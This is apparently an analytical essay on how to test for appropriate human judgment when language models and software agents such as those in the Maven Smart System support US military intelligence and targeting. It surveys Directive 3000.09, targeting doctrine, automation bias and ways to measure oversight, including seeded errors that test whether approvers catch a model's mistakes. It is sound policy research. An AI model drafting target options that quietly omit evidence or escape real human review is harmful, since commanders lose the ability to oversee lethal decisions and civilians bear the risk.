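# Testing for Appropriate Human Judgment When Language Models Support Intelligence and Targeting

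## Where do language models enter intelligence and targeting work?

US military staffs now use large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarize intelligence reports, answer questions about a battlefield and draft options for commanders. A person still approves the result. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define the phrase. Without a definition, it is unclear how to test whether a person who approves a model's work has exercised judgment or just clicked through it.

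A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text (web pages, books, computer code) to predict what text comes next. The same model can summarize a report, answer a question or write a plan without being programmed separately for each job. It writes fluently whether or not it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of how army cadets take advice from algorithms, notes that current AI errors tend to be plausible falsehoods rather than obvious breakdowns.

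Decision support is software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the 1970s, when such systems ran on elaborate hand-built decision trees.

### How a target moves from report to strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes US targeting as a cycle of six phases, which can overlap. A commander first issues objectives and guidance. Analysts then study the adversary as a set of systems, such as an air defense network with its radars, airfields and fuel. They pick out individual entities within these systems and open an electronic target folder for each. The folder is a set of linked web pages that hold the intelligence, planning and legal information about that target.

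Vetting, which is optional, and validation come next. In vetting, if staff might have misread what a site is, or if it may have both civilian and military uses, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies for their view, which is not binding. In validation, a board or similar body checks each candidate target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and military lawyers advise on the legal questions. Staff also keep a no-strike list of hospitals, schools and other protected places.

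Subordinate commanders and other agencies nominate validated targets, and staff merge the nominations into a draft priority list. Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the likely harm to civilians. The commander approves, rejects or changes the list. Units then plan their missions, confirm that the target matches the description in its folder, and strike. Analysts assess the damage afterward and may recommend a second attack.

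Staff use that sequence, called deliberate targeting, for targets known in advance. They use a faster one, called dynamic targeting, for targets that turn up during current operations, usually the present 24 hours. The same general standards apply, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may have less detail about a target before they engage it.

Even without AI, commanders receive little of the underlying detail. Targeting staff condense each target folder into a brief, and the commander normally hears a summary of the plan built on those briefs. Language models change who does the condensing. An officer who wrote a brief has read the folder, or should have, and the commander can ask that officer what was left out. The commander can ask a model the same question, but somebody still has to check its generated answer against the folder.

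### The Maven Smart System

The main US software for this work is the Maven Smart System, built by the data-analytics company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to review drone video with AI. According to Lawfare, the project won approval after a demonstration of a model that a startup had trained for $120,000 to put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The system now does much more, and the Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Every combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A senior official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel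 use Maven Smart System*).

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public description of the system. At US Central Command in 2024, Maven drew on 179 data sources and showed them on a single map. Vision software puts a yellow box around possible targets in satellite or drone imagery. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks a box, compares the available strike assets by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches its effects, all in one interface.

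Language models come in through a layer that Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed list several tools:

- Maven Threads, for analysis of documents that users upload;
- Maven Agent Studio, which supplies interactive assistants with access to the organization's own information and tools;
- Maven Logic, with which people who cannot program build functions that run on a language model.

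Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections. A Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that the models sift libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries and possible courses of action.

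Maven's language model was at first Anthropic's Claude. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over limits on Claude's use, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. A Marine Corps colonel then said that the Corps would not use Claude within Maven, Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any, would reach Maven's users.

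### Computer vision, databases and language models

Press accounts tend to call all of this "AI". *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense institute RUSI, argues that coverage of the US strikes on Iran misunderstood the technology and so missed the deeper question of how fast militaries are giving up deliberation for speed. Wood and colleagues argue more generally that critics should name the type of system they mean, because a criticism of one type often doesn't apply to another.

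When testing human judgment, it is useful to distinguish computer vision, databases and language models by how they fail. Computer vision finds and labels objects in images. If it labels a bus as a missile launcher, an analyst can check the image. Databases store and join records, such as what a building is used for, and they typically fail when an entry is out of date or attached to the wrong place. Reports blame outdated intelligence for the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war. A language model reads and writes text. It can omit a report, invent a detail or give a weak source too much weight, and its summary will still read smoothly. To catch the error, the reader has to go back to the underlying reports, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

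Errors also carry over from one technology to another. When a language model summarizes a week of computer vision detections, a mislabeled bus appears in the summary as text, and readers have to click through one or more times to see the image that would have exposed the mistake.

The best-known figure about Maven compares staff sizes. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reported that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of Operation Iraqi Freedom, the US campaign in Iraq that began in 2003. The Corps used roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. Kahn and colleagues restate this as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, which Probasco's comparison does not support.

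It also provides little evidence about language models. Probasco attributes the productivity gain to direct access to satellite data, automatic highlighting of images, and a digital workflow that carries a request from analyst to decision-maker to firing unit. In November 2024, three months after Probasco's brief came out, Palantir announced its partnership to bring Claude onto classified networks. The only evidence about language models themselves is an anonymous official's remark in Manson's book that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

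Army leaders want to go further, and Probasco describes their goal of one thousand "high-quality decisions" an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. If a cell of 20 people divided that work evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

In the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, and officials credit Maven with helping them do it. Breaking Defense reports that Maven's users at one point went through about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) in a day. That total is weak evidence about targeting, because it counts tokens used for supply requests as well as target folders, and the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what the models produced. Plenty of military work with chatbots is routine. Fortune (2026) describes versions of ChatGPT and Grok for unclassified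 material, where much of the work is paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting.

### What the model does and what the person can still see

The table matches uses of language models to the targeting steps. Public sources confirm some of the uses in the second column: searching and summarizing reports, finding patterns in detections, and proposing courses of action. The other uses, including matching records and drafting target folders, are inferred from what such tools can do with documents. The last column is also inferred, because how much evidence remains accessible depends on screen designs that the Pentagon has not made public.

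| Step | What a language model can do | What the person does | What the person can still see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence collection and analysis | Search report libraries, summarize, point out patterns | Asks questions, decides what matters | The original reports, if the person opens them; no sign of those the search missed |
| Target development | Match records from different sources, draft the target folder | Checks and corrects the folder | Source documents behind the folder's links |
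| Vetting, validation and legal review | Compare the folder with guidance and the no-strike list, flag gaps | Agencies comment; lawyers advise; a board accepts or refuses | Mostly the folder |
| Nomination and weapon matching | Rank candidates, propose options with reasons | Chooses among options, estimates civilian harm | The options on the screen, plus imagery and calculations on request |
| Commander's decision | Write the brief | Approves, rejects or changes the list | A summary of summaries |
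| Strike | Condense incoming reports | Confirms the target's identity, engages | Live sensor feeds, where a sensor is in place |
| Assessment | Draft the damage report | Judges the effect, recommends a further strike or none | Imagery from after the strike |

The person with the most authority has the least direct contact with the evidence. Analysts can open a report and read it, but a commander working through a long list usually has to rely on someone lower in the chain having done so. If the analysts worked from a model's summary, perhaps nobody in the chain has read the original report.

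### Agents that propose target options

In 2026 the Pentagon moved from tools that answer questions to tools that start work unprompted. A software agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that carries out a multi-step task for a user. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, are building Agent Network with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The department states that it does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026)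 describes a related experiment, COA-GPT, which is meant to cut the time needed to plan courses of action from days or hours to seconds.

Opinions differ on how well agents can do this. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, the software executive Vishal Sikka argues from complexity theory that a language model performs a fixed amount of computation per token and so must fail on tasks that need more. But a model can generate many more tokens on a hard problem, and current ones do, which weakens the argument. A defense intelligence security official raises a more practical concern in the same article, that offices across the department are building their own agents and keeping track of how each one performs is already a major challenge.

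The Department of War has promised rigorous testing and "operational evaluation" of Agent Network. An operational test has typical users work with a system under realistic conditions, whereas a developer's technical test checks whether the software meets its specification. The difference matters here because an agent can pass every technical test and still mislead its users.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide it into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew in 1988 disregarded correct output from the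 ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner. AI researchers working on a related problem, called scalable oversight, develop methods that help people judge AI systems' work on tasks that people cannot easily check themselves.

### Formal authority and the view from the screen

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has a reasonable answer to concerns about these uses. According to Breaking Defense, he told an audience that humans working alone make mistakes and so do machines, so the aim is a team in which software processes data quickly and a person supplies context and legal judgment. The older approach also had problems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalls analysts spending 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it, and CSIS notes that some drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan was never watched. A person with a good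 summary may well see more of what matters than one with a pile of unread reports.

But the answer depends on the person being able to notice when the software is wrong. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", citing users' ability to task the system and validate its labels. That ability gives users an opportunity to check the system, but doesn't show how often they do so or how often they catch an error when they do. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 doubted that human approval is enough to ensure control.

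Suppose agents scan several hundred reports overnight and offer a commander three options in the morning, each with a tidy rationale. The commander has full legal authority and can refuse all three. But unless someone redoes the agents' work, the commander cannot see a fourth option that the agents passed over, or a report that would have ruled out the first option.

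## What does the human judgment requirement say, and does it cover software that only advises?

A commander who picks from three options that software agents drew up overnight has full authority to decide but only a narrow view of the evidence. Whether US policy treats this as a problem depends on the wording of Directive 3000.09, which the president has ordered the Pentagon to update.

### Which text is in force

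President Trump signed the order on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the secretary of war, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days to update the directive, until September 3, and requires a review every year. By early December, no news of an updated version had surfaced, and the latest publicly known text was dated January 25, 2023. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or released a new text without publicity, so anyone quoting the directive should first check the Pentagon's Directives Division website.

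The memorandum gives few clues about what will change. It doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, fewer barriers to rapid deployment, and technology that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. A person can have that ability and still never think about whether a particular target is the right one. The Pentagon could arguably comply with the memorandum by keeping the old phrase, defining it, or replacing it with controllability.

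Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that speeds up fielding, compresses testing or curtails human judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes Gallego's doubt that the "compressed" timetable allows enough analysis. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. The new yearly review may matter to testers as much as the compressed timetable, because a test that depends on the exact wording of one edition could be out of date within a year.

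In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a Pentagon AI memo from January had "apparently removed" the human judgment requirement. But the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, from late March 2026, still describes the January 2023 directive as US policy, and Gallego's letter in June treats it as the Pentagon's core document on the subject. It seems more likely that the memo left the phrase out than that it repealed the requirement.

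The phrase is much older than today's language models. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, picks and attacks targets without further input from an operator. The 2023 edition keeps that definition almost word for word. It runs to 24 pages, up from 15, according to Breaking Defense, and adds ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that led the rewrite and later co-wrote the cadet study with Kahn, told reporters that the new edition was "not a major policy change". *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes an official who expected AI to play a growing role in weapons, and reports that officials recognized they would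 have to update the policy as the technology matured.

### What the clauses require

Paragraph 1.2.a of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) contains the core rule. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems must be designed to "allow" commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgment. Because the rule concerns what the design makes possible, the designers have arguably complied if a weapon's screen shows the operator everything relevant and the cancel button works, even if the operator approves every target without looking. A separate paragraph, 1.2.b, covers conduct and requires people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

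The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, explains that human judgment here means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require manual control of the weapon, or a "human in the loop". A commander who studies an area, decides to send in a weapon and then lets it operate autonomously can satisfy the requirement. Having a person approve each target, as in decision support, looks stricter, but it only gives that person an opportunity to exercise judgment.

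Paragraph 1.2.a.(3) requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements suit a missile launcher, where a major danger is that the operator misunderstands what the machine is about to do. They suit a language model less well, because an operator can know exactly what mode the software is in without knowing that its summary left out a report. Paragraph 1.2.a.(2) addresses this problem more directly by calling for data sources that relevant personnel can see into, audit and explain. It too contains the word "appropriate", and it ties the safeguards to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement.

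Under paragraph 2.9.b.(7), the military services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgment. This certificate is useful, but it is weaker evidence than a test of whether the same operators catch a wrong target. It also covers only operators. The next paragraph calls for training and doctrine that help commanders understand a system's capabilities and limits, but it doesn't require a certificate. This seems backwards for decision support, since commanders usually see less of the evidence than anyone below them.

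Section 3, on testing, applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the Pentagon buys it. The services must:

- verify hardware and software;
- run developmental and operational tests under realistic conditions;
- look for unanticipated behavior;
- test again after changes, so that critical safety features don't degrade.

The section doesn't mention operators or human judgment. Testers can still take them into account by using the glossary, which lists human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure. If an operator accepts a false target because the display made it look certain, and a strike follows, that is a failure under the glossary's definition, and testing should make such failures less likely.

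The directive also requires the Pentagon to write a testable version of something very close to the human judgment requirement, at least for weapons that use AI. Paragraphs 2.3.d and 2.8.b direct the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's AI chief to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for the department's AI Ethical Principles, the first of which is that personnel will exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

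### Who has to see the demonstration

Paragraph 4.1.d.(1) comes closest to requiring proof. Before the Pentagon fields certain autonomous weapons, three officials must verify that the system's capabilities, interfaces, doctrine, tactics and training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate human judgment. These officials are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Because the verification covers doctrine and training, demonstrating the software alone would not be enough.

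An earlier review takes place before formal development. The under secretary for research and engineering takes part in it instead of the under secretary for acquisition, and the officials check that the design has the capabilities needed to allow human judgment. A working group with members from the policy, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff supports both reviews.

The directive doesn't specify how to demonstrate that a system allows judgment. It sets no number of operators, type of test case or pass mark. Its text would let the three officials accept anything from a briefing to a long trial with typical crews.

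Many weapons never reach them. Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four groups from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- autonomous weapons that, under an operator's supervision, defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that engage equipment rather than people;
- autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again under supervision and against equipment;
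- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

New versions of an approved weapon are also exempt from the review unless they differ substantially in, for example, their algorithms, missions or targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A legislative provision cataloged by the Emerging Technology Observatory requires the secretary of defense to notify Congress of any such waiver within 30 days and explain the reason and expected duration.

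The first exemption matters most for decision support. A weapon that strikes only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, so no senior official has to see a demonstration that the operator can exercise judgment. The rules on design, interfaces, training and testing still hold, but each service applies them to its own weapons. The exemption makes sense if a human choice of target is a good safeguard in itself, but when that choice rests on a model's summary, a test would have to establish whether it is.

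### Three kinds of software

Paragraph 1.1.b.(7) excludes systems that "are not weapon systems", however autonomous they are. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's dictionary of military terms, which defines it as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and people they need to be self-sufficient. "Related equipment" could mean just the launcher or a whole command network.

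The glossary gives some support to the opposite reading. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapon systems that use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to operators or prioritize selected targets, provided that an operator keeps control over the decision to select. Software like Maven does several of these jobs. But the definition covers only weapon systems, and it leaves open whether software that cues targets is part of one. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

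A chatbot that summarizes intelligence reports has no connection to a weapon, and an analyst could just as well use it for a paper on grain harvests. On almost any reading, it falls outside Directive 3000.09, even if one of its summaries later leads someone to add a building to a target folder. The directive would then not require anyone to certify the chatbot's users or show that its interface allows judgment.

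Whether the directive covers a tool that ranks targets depends on where the tool is used. If a tank's fire-control software marks enemy vehicles and suggests which to shoot first, the directive applies because the software is part of a weapon system. The same algorithm could also be used in a headquarters to sort a list of nominated targets for staff who will assign them to aircraft the next day. A program manager could reasonably call this planning software and not apply the directive, even though it may well influence more strikes than the software in the tank.

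The case for coverage under Directive 3000.09 is strongest for a tool that passes approved targets to a weapon, though the 2023 text doesn't settle the question. Maven, as the Pentagon has demonstrated it, comes close to doing this. If software sends the target's identity and location to the weapon, the weapon probably couldn't function without that software. The combined system would then be semi-autonomous, subject to the rules on interfaces, training and testing but exempt from senior review. A skeptic could answer that radios also carry targets to weapons, and nobody certifies radio operators under the directive.

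If the directive applies, how people approve targets can change the system's category. An operator may select individual targets or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but selecting a type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, does not count. So if a commander approves "all launchers of this type" and the software picks out the individual launchers and sends them to a weapon, no operator has selected those launchers in the directive's sense. The system would be autonomous and would probably need senior review.

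The operator's decision separates advising from selecting. The glossary defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", while a semi-autonomous weapon may identify "potential targets", which become selected targets when the operator decides to engage them. If the operator accepts whatever the software proposes, the software has in practice done the selecting, but the system's category stays the same because the definition depends on how the Pentagon intends the weapon to work. The Department of War's assurance that Agent Network does not select or strike targets closely follows the directive's test for an autonomous weapon, but it leaves open how much of the selecting the commander still does.

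CSIS would close the gap by treating the software-driven kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal calls for a new definition, which suggests that the current one doesn't clearly cover such software. The drawback is that almost everything a headquarters uses, including maps and weather forecasts, feeds into targeting, and the Pentagon can't review all of it as strictly as it reviews weapons. A narrower option would be to cover only software whose output names a particular person, object or place to attack. That would include the headquarters ranking tool and exclude most chatbots, although a chatbot that drafts target folders would have to be included.

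### Rules that apply to the rest

Software outside the directive is still subject to other rules. The law of war binds the people who plan and approve attacks, whatever software they use. The DoD AI Ethical Principles, which the defense secretary adopted in February 2020, cover the department's AI capabilities in general. Besides judgment and care, they require that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and that AI capabilities have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses. This last requirement is hard to apply to a language model, because the same chatbot can draft a leave request and summarize strike intelligence, and testing it on leave requests reveals little about how well it summarizes intelligence.

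The department has had trouble putting these ideas into practice. A 2021 Pentagon memo turned the earlier principles into six tenets of "responsible AI". NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, which surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The projects included tools to identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. Four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The review's director, Alissa Czyz, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, which carries less weight than a department instruction.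 The office that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its 10 authorized positions.

Targeting doctrine governs the approval step. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026, so staff who know the 2018 steps should check them against it. Under the 2018 edition, a target proposed by a model would have to pass the same validation as any other. That may be the main safeguard for a headquarters tool, but the validation procedure doesn't measure how often the people who follow it catch a mistake.

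NSPM-11 is broader than the directive it updates. It requires rigorous testing of all AI that the national security agencies adopt, including chatbots as well as weapons. It gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI to the White House. It also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security, along with the associated guidance, and ordered a new governance policy within 90 days.

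AI companies' terms of use once set another limit. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth ordered vendors on January 9 to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and the Pentagon then came into conflict with Anthropic when the company refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. If vendors can no longer set conditions, more depends on the department's own rules.

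### What Congress may add

Congress could put part of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved AI and autonomous weapons provisions in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defense policy. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the provisions, argued that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill refers to human judgment but doesn't detail what it would look like. The bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. It would require the Pentagon to report incidents with such weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety testing.

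As described, the bill would make it harder for a future secretary to drop the requirement, but would not make the requirement easier to test. The reporting rules are aimed at fully autonomous weapons, so they probably would not cover software that only advises. The bill's status is also unclear. The Institute for Law & AI described negotiations as under way after the committees had finished their drafts, and both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it. Last year's act may do more for decision support, because it calls for a standard framework to assess the AI models that the Pentagon already uses. However, assessing only the model would not show what people do with its output.

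### Flexible or vague?

The Pentagon has a good argument for leaving "appropriate" undefined. In United Nations talks, US officials have maintained that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the situation. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to react, so its judgment mostly consists of deciding beforehand when to switch on the automatic defenses. Staff who plan to strike a building next week have time to read every report about it. A single rule for both cases would either keep the crew from defending the ship in time or require too little of the planners. Horowitz made a related point in 2023, when he told Breaking Defense that the directive prohibits no particular weapon and instead sets requirements for all of them.

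Human Rights Watch objects that the standard is vague. If nobody has defined the appropriate level of judgment, the people running a program can call almost any level appropriate, and an outsider has no way to show that the program fell short. The objection is strong when a person only clicks to approve, because the click can pass for judgment.

Other governments haven't found a more precise phrase. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", NATO uses "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control". A tester would have as much trouble with "meaningful" as with "appropriate", although the last phrase sounds more demanding.

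Many legal standards are worded just as vaguely. "Reasonable care" works because courts have published thousands of decisions about what is reasonable for a surgeon or a truck driver. The senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 could have created a similar record, but the public can't see them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed. Semi-autonomous weapons don't go through senior review, and neither does software that the Pentagon doesn't count as part of a weapon.

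Both sides could be right, because the level of judgment can vary by use while the method for setting it stays the same. The Pentagon could require every program, including those for advisory software, to write down before testing which decisions a person must make, what that person needs to see, and what result would count as a failure.

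## What would show that a person exercised judgment?

A program has to define judgment before it can write down in advance what would count as a failure of it. It could define judgment as opportunity (the design lets a person examine the evidence and refuse), process (the person did examine the evidence and weighed alternatives), or outcome (decisions are better because the person took part).

Directive 3000.09 mostly follows the opportunity reading, since it asks for designs that "allow" judgment. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), on the legal and moral risks of language models in military decisions, is closer to the process reading and treats "meaningful human deliberation" as a prerequisite for human control. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues start from outcomes in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They see reducing risk as the main purpose of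 oversight and ask what a person needs in order to do that.

A person can easily meet one definition of judgment and fail another. An officer who could open every source report and reject any target, but approves 40 without looking, had the opportunity and skipped the process. A more diligent colleague who reads all 40 folders and considers other explanations for each site, but still approves every target the model got wrong, followed a sound process that did not improve the outcome. A third officer rejects every target within 200 meters of a school and reads nothing more. If the model's mistakes happen to cluster near schools, decisions improve even though the officer weighed almost no evidence. A fourth officer follows a process but has no real opportunity to stop the target, because the software has already sent it to an aircrew by the time the officer has studied the folder, concluded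 that the site is a clinic and clicked "reject".

One bad result is weak evidence that a person failed to exercise judgment. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized the team to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos had consulted several sources, which all agreed, so it would be odd to conclude that nobody had exercised judgment.

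Used alone, the outcome reading could also favor removing the person who checks the model. *Machine Learning Weapons* (2020) argues that human control may become unnecessary for complying with the law of war, or even harmful to it. If a model is right more often than the officer who checks it, the officer's changes could make a target list worse. To find out, testers would have to compare people using the model with the model alone and with an unaided baseline of similar people working on the same cases without it. Even if the officer made things worse, many people would still want a person to decide. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, report the argument that weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgment, which humans ought to make even if a machine could do it lawfully. A test therefore needs evidence on all three readings.

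### Test criteria from the law of war

The law of war provides firmer criteria than the word "appropriate" because it already sets out what an attacker must do. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) quotes a draft text from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that also links human judgment to this law. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" to ensure compliance with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack.

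Distinction means telling combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes the Pentagon's revised Law of War Manual, which requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. This suggests a test case that developers might overlook, in which the evidence is too thin and the right response is to refuse or ask for more. For example, a model might write that a compound "serves as a command post" when the reports only record that two men with radios visited it. An officer who applies the presumption should notice that the reports don't establish the compound's use.

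Proportionality forbids attacks when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Reasonable officers can disagree about close cases, so a tester often can't mark one answer as correct. But they can write two versions of a target folder that differ only in whether the building next door is empty or houses 60 families, and give each version to a comparable group of officers. If both groups approve the strike equally often, they probably aren't weighing civilian harm, unless the military advantage is so large or so small that the families wouldn't change the answer.

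Attackers must also take feasible precautions to verify that a target is a military objective. A Department of Defense announcement of the 2023 revision adds that the law doesn't stop commanders from acting quickly on a good-faith assessment of the information they have. So what is feasible depends partly on how much time there is. When staff have time to open the original reports, a tester can check whether they did.

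The good-faith standard judges a commander on what was known at the time, so it also limits how testers can use outcomes. A seeded error is a mistake that testers deliberately put in the model's output or source data to see whether people catch it. A test that uses one is fair only if the evidence available to the person is enough to expose the mistake.

### What the debate on human control adds

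The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. According to Horowitz and Scharre, the campaign group Article 36 first used it in 2013. Some supporters see it as a way to ensure that weapons comply with existing law, and others see it as a separate requirement that even a lawful weapon could fail. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the concept works badly in military settings and propose replacing control with command.

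The group Article 36 (2016) warned that human legal judgment could become so diluted as to be meaningless if "an attack" comes to cover more and more. This warning applies directly to target lists, because when a commander approves 80 sites with one signature, one act of judgment has to cover all of them. A tester should decide beforehand whether to look for judgment about each site or about the list as a whole.

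The proposed definitions overlap a good deal. Together with the legal duties, they support a short list of six properties.

Most accounts of human judgment first require that the person have adequate information. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, say users need accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. When a language model summarizes information for them, users also need a way to find out what it left out.

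The person should also understand the system's limits. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to recognize a risk and know what to do about it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, compare a skilled operator to an animal handler who notices subtle cues about what the animal is likely to do. An analyst might learn, for instance, that a particular model tends to drop the word "possibly" when it summarizes a report.

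Forming a view independently of the advice is less prominent in this literature, though Horowitz and Scharre's call for "informed, conscious decisions" points toward it. It matters because an officer's approval adds little to the model's recommendation if the officer reads the recommendation first and then looks for reasons to agree.

Saxon (2016), in *A human touch*, predicted that faster autonomous technology would eventually make the directive's standard "ineffective and irrelevant". Wood and Rebera add that judgment is a limited resource that fatigue, stress and overload use up. A test of rested officers on their first ten targets could therefore miss a decline in judgment by the tenth hour of a shift.

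The power to refuse has to be real. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores objections by default. Refusal can also be formally allowed but ruin a person's career. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone that crashed, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

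The final property is sensitivity to whether the advice is right. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) uses a thermometer to explain a related idea, that a system under human control should respond to the relevant human reasons. The mercury moves with temperature but does not move when only the humidity changes. An officer's approvals should likewise depend on whether the target is valid, not on how neatly the model formatted the folder.

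### From properties to measures

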